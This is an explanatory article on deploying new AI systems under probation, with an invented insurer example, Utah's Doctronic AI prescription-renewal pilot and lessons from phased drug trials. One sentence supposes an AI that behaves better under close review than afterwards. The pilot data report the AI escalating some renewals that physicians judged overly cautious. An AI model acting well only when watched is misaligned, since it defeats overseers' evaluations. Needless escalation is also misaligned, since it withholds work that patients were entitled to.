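# Probationary deployment of new AI systems, with their results tracked separately

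## What a probationary deployment is

A probationary deployment is the use of a new AI system for real work under restrictions that the operator intends to lift once the system's record justifies it. The operator starts the system on a small share of cases, tracks its results separately from those of people or older systems, and compares the two. If the results are good enough, the operator gives the system more work and eventually stops tracking its results separately. If they are bad, the operator takes the work back. Similar, older practices include trial periods for new employees, phased testing of new drugs and gradual release of software updates.

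### The five parts

A probationary deployment has five parts. The operator sets a limit on exposure, the number of cases, users or decisions the system can affect at a given stage. It keeps a separate record of the results it attributes to the AI system (some people call these segregated metrics). It compares those results with a standard, usually a control group of similar cases handled without the new system over the same period. It states an exit rule in advance, the condition that ends a stage or the whole probation. It also keeps the power to reset the system, or return it to an earlier stage, which it may do because of a failure, a change to the system or a new kind of use.

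In an invented example, an insurer receives 20,000 home-insurance claims a month, and its clerks wrongly refuse 3 per cent of both large and small claims. It wants an AI system to decide claims on its own. For three months, it gives the system 400 randomly chosen small claims a month. Senior adjusters re-examine all 400, along with an equal number of randomly chosen small claims that clerks decided, without knowing who decided which. Before the trial, the insurer writes down that the system may handle 2,000 claims a month if its rate of wrong refusals over the first 1,200 is at most one percentage point above the clerks'. The head of claims can return all the work to the clerks on the same day.

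If the system is worse than anyone expected and wrongly refuses 9 per cent of its claims, the full arrangement limits the harm to 36 customers a month, and the adjusters can see the gap between its error rate and the usual 3 per cent. Without a limit on exposure, the system would answer all 20,000 claims and wrongly refuse 1,800 in the first month. With the limit but no separate record, the insurer would see only the company-wide rate, which would rise from 3 per cent to 3.12, and most managers would put that down to chance.

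The 9 per cent is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison, because a storm may have filled the month with awkward claims that the clerks would have got wrong just as often. Without an exit rule, the trial can run too long or end too soon. The adjusters may re-examine files for years because nobody has decided what would satisfy them, or an executive short of staff may declare success after one lucky fortnight. And if the insurer has already dismissed its clerks, nobody can take the claims back, however precisely the adjusters measure the damage.

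Software engineers know that an overall average can hide a fault in a new version. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for people who run large online services, gives the example of a faulty new version that serves 5 per cent of the traffic and fails 20 per cent of its requests. The overall error rate is only 1 per cent, which may look like ordinary noise, but the fault is obvious when engineers split the figures by version.

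*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways operators can limit exposure to a new system. They can release it to a subset of users while the old version runs alongside it, so that users can return to the old version. They can also automate decisions in phases, according to the stakes and how much confidence users have in the system. According to the paper, running several such strategies at once is complex and expensive.

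Published exit rules are rarer, but *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* describes one used by Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for criminal-justice agencies. Recidiviz grades AI outputs as good, partial or bad. A system advances only when its rates of bad and partial outputs both meet a threshold that tightens with each stage. Recidiviz also has criteria for rolling a system back, which still apply after full release.

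### Shadow mode and canaries

Before real use, an operator can run the system in shadow mode, on live cases but with nobody acting on its output. In medicine this is usually called a silent trial or silent deployment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs in the background and logs its outputs, which evaluators later compare with patient outcomes. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, the researchers hid the AI's output from radiologists and other clinicians so that it had no influence on care, and reviewed it afterwards.

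Shadow mode is a preparation for probation, since nothing depends on the output yet. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that such silent deployment cannot establish whether a workflow improves outcomes once people act on the AI's predictions. In interviews with 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) found the same limit in products such as recommender systems, where users can't react to the shadow predictions because they never see them. The insurer could use shadow mode to learn which claims its system would refuse, but not which customers would appeal and which would give up.

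A canary is a small, time-limited release of a software change, which engineers compare with the unchanged version before releasing it more widely. The name comes from the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Google calls the part of the service that receives the change "the canary" and the rest "the control". A canary usually tests a change to software that a company already runs, and may last half an hour. A probation can give a system work that people used to do, and the insurer's probation takes months. The canary method also may not transfer neatly to AI models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases are standard practice in software, but that their use for AI models on changing data has had little formal study.

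People use all these terms loosely. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had one to four stages before full release, which they variously called test, dev, canary, staging, shadow or A/B. In medicine, the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites 2026 work by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in the terminology of silent trials and no formal guidance on how to run one.

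### Neighbouring arrangements

Pre-release testing happens before anyone depends on the system, so it is safer for the public than probation, and it is also cheaper. A system that fails it should not reach a real claimant. But test environments differ from real use, as Google notes about its own, and tests do not cover every situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour of models that work unattended for long periods. It argues that developers also have to watch a model closely in use, build in safeguards that can intervene, and be able to halt or reverse the release. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) adds that failures found through monitoring can improve the next round of tests.

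A pilot can have limited exposure and careful records but no exit rule. Many pilots end on a set date. Lu and colleagues describe the regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes some rules so that a company can try a product on real customers, at small scale and for a limited time. The sandbox closes when the time runs out, whether the results are good, bad or too few to judge, and somebody then has to decide what they mean. In a probationary deployment, people decide how to judge the results before they come in. This difference matters more as governments let AI systems into regulated work, as Utah has done with prescription renewals.

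In a probationary deployment, the heavy checking is temporary. After the system graduates, residual monitoring continues, such as the review of a random sample. A hospital may instead want a clinician to review every AI draft indefinitely, which is permanent monitoring rather than probation. Poursoltan and colleagues say this may be the right long-term setting for many applications, and they do not treat greater automation as the natural goal.

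### Restricted access

Restricted access limits who may use a system, however reliable it is, to prevent misuse or give defenders time. It looks much like probation from the outside, because both involve a short list of users, close monitoring and talk of a wider release later.

Anthropic's current models show the difference. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is offered only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences because it "could be used both for good and for harm". Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Since the public already uses the model, doubt about whether it works cannot explain the restriction.

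Anthropic followed the same logic in an earlier case, *Project Glasswing*, announced in April 2026. It gave eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similarly powerful tools. Anthropic made wider release of such models depend on progress with safeguards that detect and block dangerous output. OpenAI had also cited the risk of misuse in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

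A good record ends a probation, but it doesn't end restricted access. It may even strengthen the case for restriction, because a model that finds software flaws more reliably is also more useful to an attacker. Restricted access ends when circumstances outside the record change, for instance when the safeguards work or the defenders have finished their repairs.

One release can serve to guard against both misuse and misalignment (conduct that departs from what people intended). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts both protections under one heading, external deployment. An operator worried about both needs a separate condition for release for each, because ten thousand cases without an error are no evidence about what a malicious user could do.

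### The argument for probation

The case for probation rests on five premises:

1. Serious failures appear while exposure is still small.
2. Reviewers can trace those failures to the AI system and tell them from background error.
3. Enough cases accumulate in the time available.
4. The system's conduct on probation carries over to the period afterwards.
5. Somebody acts on the record.

Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

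A small deployment can hide failures that depend on scale. Google notes that performance defects typically show up only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour will probably miss them. Similarly, few fraudsters will study how to deceive the insurer's system while it decides 2 per cent of claims, but many more may do so once it decides all of them. Rare faults can also go unnoticed. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 has only about an 11 per cent chance of appearing in the first 1,200.

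A failure can also be recorded against the wrong group. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. When the AI and the human abstractors disagreed, the AI was right in nearly half of the cases. A hospital that counted every disagreement against the AI could have nearly doubled the AI's apparent error rate. One group can also affect the other's results. Google gives the example of a user whose first request goes to the canary and whose second, altered by the canary's reply, goes to the control. At the insurer, a customer whom the AI wrongly refuses may file again and reach a clerk, who then has to deal with the AI's mistake.

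How fast cases accumulate depends mostly on the kind of work. *The silent trial* lists sufficient patient volume as one of the conditions for testing a medical AI within a reasonable time. In software, one engineer told Shankar and colleagues that a staged deployment could take several months. The insurer will have its 1,200 small claims in three months, but perhaps only a dozen claims for houses that burnt down, and a wrong refusal of one of those may be discovered in court two years later.

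Even a long, clean record only shows how the system performed in the past, on the cases it was given and with the people who were watching it. Recidiviz keeps evaluating after launch because the AI models underneath its products can change unpredictably. The insurer might start using its system for commercial claims, or its adjusters might read less closely. An AI system that could recognise close review might also behave better during it than afterwards. The operator would not notice some of these changes, and a reset deals only with the ones it knows about.

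Finally, people have to respond to the problems that turn up. Google warns that when a canary process raises too many false alarms, operators may disable or ignore it. Ten of the 18 engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues mentioned a central queue of faults in their live systems, which was often too long to work through in good time. A team in the same study had more success with a customer-service chatbot, raising its share of traffic very slowly and watching the results. When the chatbot suggested something odd, a colleague from the product side would report it and ask whether to filter such replies out. The engineer who described the launch credited its success to catching failures at that stage.

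*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, names two main weaknesses of staged releases and pilot studies, one of which is that their results may not generalise. A pilot in one setting may not predict results in another, and wide adoption can cancel an effect found in a small experiment. For example, an insurer whose AI pays claims within a day may win customers, but it loses that advantage if every insurer's AI does the same. This is a reason to doubt that limited exposure will reveal the important failures, and that a system will behave in wider deployment as it did on probation.

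Their other objection would hold even if all five premises were true. A pilot that resembles the intended use requires some real deployment, so it already exposes people to the risk under study. The insurer learns about its system's errors partly from the 36 customers a month whom the system wrongly refuses. Shadow mode would spare them, but the insurer would learn nothing about how customers respond. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether the operator can undo the harm, so it is weaker for a refused claim, which an adjuster can reverse within days, than for a drug that a patient has already swallowed.

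## A worked case: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by answering questions from an AI system instead of going to a doctor. Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians, built the system. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but in 2024 Utah's legislature created an AI policy office that can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first of its kind that any US state had approved.

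The terms are public in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the word "draft", state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025. The agreement includes a limit on exposure, a separate record and three phases of progressively lighter review, but it has no control group and its exit rule is incomplete.

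### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician originally prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, mainly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes injections and controlled substances, which US law restricts because people may abuse them. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

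To renew a prescription, the patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software matches the name on the label to the patient. It then checks Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs, for a newer prescription. The AI asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

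If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah, who makes the decision. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals while Doctronic keeps to the terms. Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who is responsible for it.

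### Three phases of review

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends its renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses the escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance every year.

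The risk changes most between the first two phases. In phase one, the AI in effect drafts prescriptions for a physician to approve, so the physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes any pills. In phase two, the physician may discover the mistake after the patient has been taking the drug for days, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review.

Utah's AI office may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The agreement has no rule for returning the system from phase two to phase one. Such a rule would be useful because Doctronic promises, in a proposal that forms part of the agreement, to update the system regularly and use clinical outcomes in the AI's training. The office could order a return to phase one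 by amending the terms, but nobody has written down what kind of error or update would require it.

### How Doctronic and the state keep the record

Doctronic must label each AI renewal so that pharmacists know where it came from. It must log every decision and send the state a monthly report. The report gives how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It also includes complaints, observations from Doctronic's physicians and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The agreement rates for acceptances and denials have to be separate because the AI can err in either direction. If it escalated nearly everything, it would rarely approve an unsafe renewal, but it would be of little use.

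The state most needs to know whether patients come to harm, and agreement with physicians is only a stand-in for that. Doctronic has to report any harm it learns of, but it may not hear about a patient who falls ill weeks later and goes to a hospital. The physician who first prescribed the drug might notice, but may not know about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell that physician. The company does send its renewal data to Surescripts, where other clinics' record systems can find it.

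### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months, all in phase one. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* explains that in the other 9 per cent the physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of all cases. Physicians considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

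Out of every 100 requests, physicians accepted about 66 renewals at once and had doubts about six or seven. They thought the AI was right to escalate about 19 requests and could have renewed the other nine it escalated.

The state also reported a higher figure, 97 per cent, which counts the recommendations that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, and approved the renewal in about two-thirds of those cases. The 91 per cent figure is safer to use, because this second review could only raise the AI's score and could not catch a bad recommendation that the first physician had approved.

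The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, says that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, much of the 9 per cent may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. To show this properly, the state would need two physicians to judge the same random sample of cases, including the ones nobody disputed, without seeing each other's answers or the AI's.

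The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had developed kidney disease but it never came up in the conversation, the physician could approve the renewal in good faith, and the renewal would be recorded as a success.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but does not give the number of cases. The 9 per cent could be nine doubtful renewals out of 100 or 90 out of 1,000, and the second would be much firmer evidence.

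The other early evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its AI and a physician disagreed, and it rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but officials thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. But a physician had approved every prescription, so the absence of incidents is stronger evidence about the AI and the physician together than about the AI alone.

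The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in reaching phase two. There is no sign that they were lenient, and they objected to one recommendation in eleven. Still, the state had to trust the company for the most important numbers in the record, though it has since begun an independent evaluation.

Doctronic also said it had learned from the unnecessary escalations. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This may well be sensible, but the tuned system would not be quite the same as the one that scored 91 per cent.

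### The missing pass marks

The agreement's benchmarks for phase one are the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no numerical threshold for any of these, although the state said in April that it could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

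Utah did set thresholds in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In a comparison of the two pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both fall short. Legion's AI covers a narrower set of drugs, so it may be unfair to hold Doctronic to the same thresholds, but nobody can tell from Doctronic's agreement what the right ones would be.

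The state may have had reason to leave the required agreement rate open. In October 2025 it may not have known how often physicians agree with each other about renewals, and 98 per cent might have been impossible even for a good human colleague. Doctronic's earlier evidence would have been a poor guide because it came from a different task. Its proposal cites a study, co-written by both founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care video visits. Agreement on renewals turned out to be considerably lower. But phase one has no real exit rule without a number, and the state could have set one for the remaining cases after seeing the first 100.

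The size of the first phase has also been unclear. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients. In January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. According to the state's published answers, the contract has since changed so that each group of medications advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions, whereas the whole pilot used to advance after 250 in total. The AI office must still approve the move.

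The new rule is much better. Under the old one, most of the 250 prescriptions could have been for common blood-pressure pills, and if those had gone well, blood thinners would have entered phase two after physicians had reviewed only a handful of prescriptions for them. If the state's groups match the nine classes in the formulary (the list of permitted drugs), physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. But counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the test within each group, because several prescriptions may belong to one person. Pavelle says that many customers come back almost immediately for a second or third drug.

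Accounts of phase two also conflict. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare, after interviewing the founders, reported that the company would check 10 per cent of cases in that phase. If each patient had one renewal, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and phase two would offer no more protection than the agreement requires in phase three. The state's list of changes to the contract does not include this reduction, so the full review presumably still applies.

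### The dispute with the doctors

The head of the Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating physicians, said its members learned of the pilot from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that the AI would renew prescriptions for drugs with side effects and dangerous interactions without the necessary clinical oversight.

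The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their suggestions. They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the results with them and to help assess future proposals.

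This is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which was about what happens once the physician no longer checks renewals first. The state was relying on the results of phase one to address that worry, and it had not said how good those results would have to be.

Other doctors were uneasy too. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to express concern about the pilot and urge it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that he did not oppose AI prescribing but wanted the AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, was more favourable and described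 the pilot's safeguards as meaningful.

One criticism was that the AI had access to too little of the patient's history. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full health record may also show failing kidneys, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the full record, but decided that Doctronic should instead recommend it or offer a free video visit, and write down the reason if the patient refuses both.

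They argued that ordinary medicine often does no better. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription from the dispensing history alone, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals after a quick look. A strict rule would also shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22 per cent of adults in Utah by one estimate. The memorandum acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A full record also matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

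Officials gave two reasons for thinking the remaining risk was small, and neither is entirely convincing. The first was that the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for patients on several blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the formulary. The second was that a physician reviews every renewal, but phase two removes that safeguard.

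The memorandum did propose several useful changes. It recommended dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal. It also called for Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

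The worries about flecainide and the blood thinners came from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards who had looked at the list of drugs, not from the record of renewals. For a rare and serious danger like this, an expert's objection was worth more than a high agreement rate over a few hundred renewals.

### After the first year

Progress has been slower than Doctronic expected. In July Perrone reported that the company hoped to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in August the pilot was still in phase one. The 12-month term began when the parties signed in October 2025, more than two months before the public launch, and it ran out in October 2026. According to the AI office's published answers, officials have to decide whether the pilot continues. The office can grant a 12-month extension.

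The state wanted to find out whether easier renewals help people keep taking their medicine and save money, but it planned to collect most of that evidence in the later phases. Because phase one takes up most of the first term, officials have to decide on an extension knowing a fair amount about whether physicians agree with the AI but very little about whether patients are better off.

Utah has approved more pilots. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported on three in October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic-floor therapy. The third company, Nolla Health, has an AI that can start a treatment, unlike Doctronic's. It prescribes creams and other topical drugs to adults with non-severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's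 *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the Nolla pilot's three stages, which follow the same pattern as the earlier pilots.

| Pilot | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Physician reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10 per cent, monthly |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |
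| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly |

Nolla's first stage is the shortest, although officials acknowledge that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. This is probably because a poorly chosen acne cream does less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and the patient can stop using the cream. The AI office says it is less willing to test a use when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

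The state has also changed how it assesses applicants. Outside evaluators will now examine new proposals, and a working group from the Medical Licensing Board discusses them with the AI office. Officials told the board that they had about 40 proposals waiting.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device under federal law, in which case it might have needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began. The AI office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority. If the FDA decided that such systems need its permission, a good record in Utah would not exempt them.

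## Dividing the introduction into stages: the model of clinical trials

The drugs whose prescriptions Utah's AI systems renew also went through phases before any doctor could prescribe them. Clinical trials are among the best-documented ways of introducing something risky gradually, and several proposals for testing AI copy them. Each phase involves more patients than the last and is designed to answer a different question. Anyone who adapts the idea for AI can easily increase the numbers at each stage but forget to change the question.

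### What each phase asks

| Phase | Question | Usual size | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is the drug too toxic for further tests in people, and how does the body process it? | 20–80 people, typically healthy volunteers | Evidence that people tolerate it |
| II | Does it seem to work in patients, at what dose, and with what short-term side effects? | A few hundred patients | Results promising enough to justify a large trial |
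| III | Do its benefits to patients outweigh its risks? | 300–3,000 patients | A regulator's approval |
| IV | What else appears in ordinary use? | Varies | None: the drug is already on sale, though new findings may add warnings |

These sizes come from the FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017), which also explains how the patients and measurements change between phases. In Phase II, researchers usually choose patients with the target disease and no other illness that might obscure the drug's effect. They often measure a biomarker, a laboratory value such as blood cholesterol, which may respond within weeks. In Phase III, they recruit people who resemble the eventual users, follow them for longer, and generally look at how patients feel and function and whether they survive.

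Developers may merge Phases I and II for a drug that is too toxic to give to healthy people. They may also shorten or skip Phase II if they already understand a drug's action and safety well.

By this standard, Utah's pilot with Doctronic is closer to one long phase than to three. Its steps change how many renewals physicians review and when, but the main measure throughout is whether physicians agree with the AI. A sequence modelled on drug trials might first test whether the AI collects the facts a physician would need, then whether physicians agree with its decisions, and finally how its patients' health compares with that of similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

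### How many drugs each phase stops

Most drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that, from 2014 to 2023, 47 per cent of drugs in Phase I got through it, as did 28 per cent in Phase II and 55 per cent in Phase III, and regulators approved 92 per cent of those that companies submitted. At these rates, out of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 47 reach Phase II, 13 reach Phase III, seven reach a regulator and six or seven reach the market.

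Drugs fail most often in Phase II, the first serious test of whether they work. But only slightly more than half of the drugs that pass Phase II go on to pass Phase III. If companies sold drugs based on Phase II results alone, nearly half of those drugs would be ones that now fail in Phase III.

These rates show that many drugs are dropped, but not whether the right ones are. A company may drop a good drug to save money, and a trial may miss a real benefit. Still, *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that roughly half of the drugs it followed failed late, mainly because of concerns about safety, efficacy or both. It also found that companies and researchers had not published most of the failed drugs' results in peer-reviewed journals, so anyone who judges a field by its published trials will think it more successful than it is.

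The FDA's 22 cases show how a promising early result can mislead. Phase III results contradicted Phase II results on effectiveness in 14 cases, on safety in one, and on both in seven. The FDA picked the cases from a larger pool as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

Some of the drugs improved a biomarker but harmed patients. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug for preventing heart disease, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in Phase II. It did so again in a Phase III trial with more than 15,000 people, but those who took it were 25 per cent more likely to suffer a major cardiac event and 58 per cent more likely to die than those on a placebo. Semagacestat, for Alzheimer's disease, lowered the blood level of a protein that many researchers blame for the illness, but patients' thinking got worse. Likewise, physicians could come to agree with Doctronic's AI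 more often without any improvement in patients' health.

Better measurements do not always solve the problem. In a trial of 399 patients with bleeding in the brain, the clotting drug recombinant factor VIIa appeared to reduce deaths and disability. In the next trial, with nearly 850 patients, about 20 per cent died whether or not they received the drug, and dangerous blood clots were more common among those who did. Part of the explanation may be luck, because companies take forward the drugs with the best early results, and some of those results overstate how well the drugs work.

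The CoStar stent, a tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery, shows what can happen when a regulator skips the larger trial. European authorities approved it after a small study suggested that it was as good as its rivals, and doctors used it widely. The FDA required a large controlled trial first. Among its 1,700 American patients, 11 per cent of those with the CoStar stent had a heart attack, had their artery narrow again or died of a heart problem within eight months, compared with 6.9 per cent of those with an established stent.

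### The TGN1412 trial

A stage that exposes only a few people can still harm all of them. TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer, TeGenero, had seen no toxic effects in animals. On 13 March 2006, a contract research company, Parexel, first gave it to people in a rented unit at a London hospital. Six healthy young men received the drug and two received salt water.

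*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which staff began infusions at 8 a.m. and started a new one every ten minutes. Back pain and severe headaches set in 50 to 90 minutes after the drug, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

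The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., when the first man could barely have begun to feel ill. If the staff had treated one man and waited two hours, they would probably have seen enough to stop, and the other five would have been unharmed.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), TeGenero planned to wait at least 14 days between stages, each with a group of eight men, but left almost no time between men in the same group. The regulator's medical assessor did not question this short gap. The Society could find no compelling reason for treating the men together except speed, cost, convenience and slightly tidier measurements.

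TeGenero had also foreseen the danger. In a letter on the company's headed paper, an expert told the ethics committee that a violent release of immune signals was unlikely but possible, and promised close monitoring for it. But an off-site laboratory analysed the blood samples, and the doctors did not have its results as the men fell ill.

The Society also pointed out that if the drug had been harmless and six of the eight men had fallen ill for some other reason, the probability that those six would be exactly the men who had received the drug would have been 1 in 28, or about 3.6 per cent. That is modest evidence by the usual standards of statistics, but nobody seriously doubted that the drug was responsible, because healthy people almost never collapse after an infusion of salt water and the timing fitted.

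For the same reason, one man would have been enough. But a single case can serve as a warning only when the harm is quick and unmistakable. The insurer in the earlier example would learn very little from one wrong refusal, because its clerks also wrongly refuse 3 per cent of claims.

### Leaving time for harm to appear

After the trial, a British expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended that researchers give the first dose of a novel, potentially high-risk drug to only one person and wait long enough for any reaction to develop (reported in CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The European Medicines Agency now expects a similar procedure for every group of volunteers (*Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*). One person receives the drug first, and a second may receive a placebo at the same time. The researchers wait, review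 all the data from these volunteers, and treat the rest of the group only if no stopping rule applies. They may depart from this procedure if they give a clear scientific reason.

The length of the wait depends on how the drug acts and how uncertain the researchers are. They can arrange in advance to extend a review if new data warrant it, but they must formally amend the trial's plan to shorten one. A volunteer may have a serious reaction on the seventh day, after the team has decided to raise the dose based on 48 hours of safety data, so the guideline tells researchers to review the data from all earlier groups at each decision, not just the latest group. The EMA issued this version after a volunteer died in a French trial in January 2016, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA revises guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017).

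Waiting slows a trial, but good design can reduce the delay. The Royal Statistical Society compared two ways of giving a drug to six people and a placebo to six others. Treating all 12 one at a time takes 11 waits. Treating them in pairs, with one person on the drug and one on the placebo, takes only five, and researchers can still see how each person responds to the drug before giving it to the next.

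By the same reasoning, the number of people a fault in an AI system can reach before anyone can notice it is roughly the number of cases the system handles per hour multiplied by the hours until the harm shows. In the TGN1412 trial, with one infusion every ten minutes and about an hour until the first symptoms, that number was six.

A limit on the total number of cases does not solve this. The insurer's AI is allowed to decide 400 claims a month, and its first stage ends after 1,200. If the senior adjusters take three months to report on a claim, the AI will have finished the stage before they report on the first one. Even if the adjusters were faster, the AI could decide all 400 claims in the first few minutes of the month. The insurer would do better to let it decide 20, wait for the adjusters' verdict on those, and then continue. The delay would be small, and a gross fault would affect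 20 customers instead of 400.

Some harm appears too late to be checked between batches. A court may take two years to expose a wrong refusal, and the insurer can hardly wait that long before starting the next batch. It has to use the adjusters' opinion as an early sign, and keep the AI away from claims where that opinion is a poor guide or a mistake would be ruinous.

### Silent trials of medical AI

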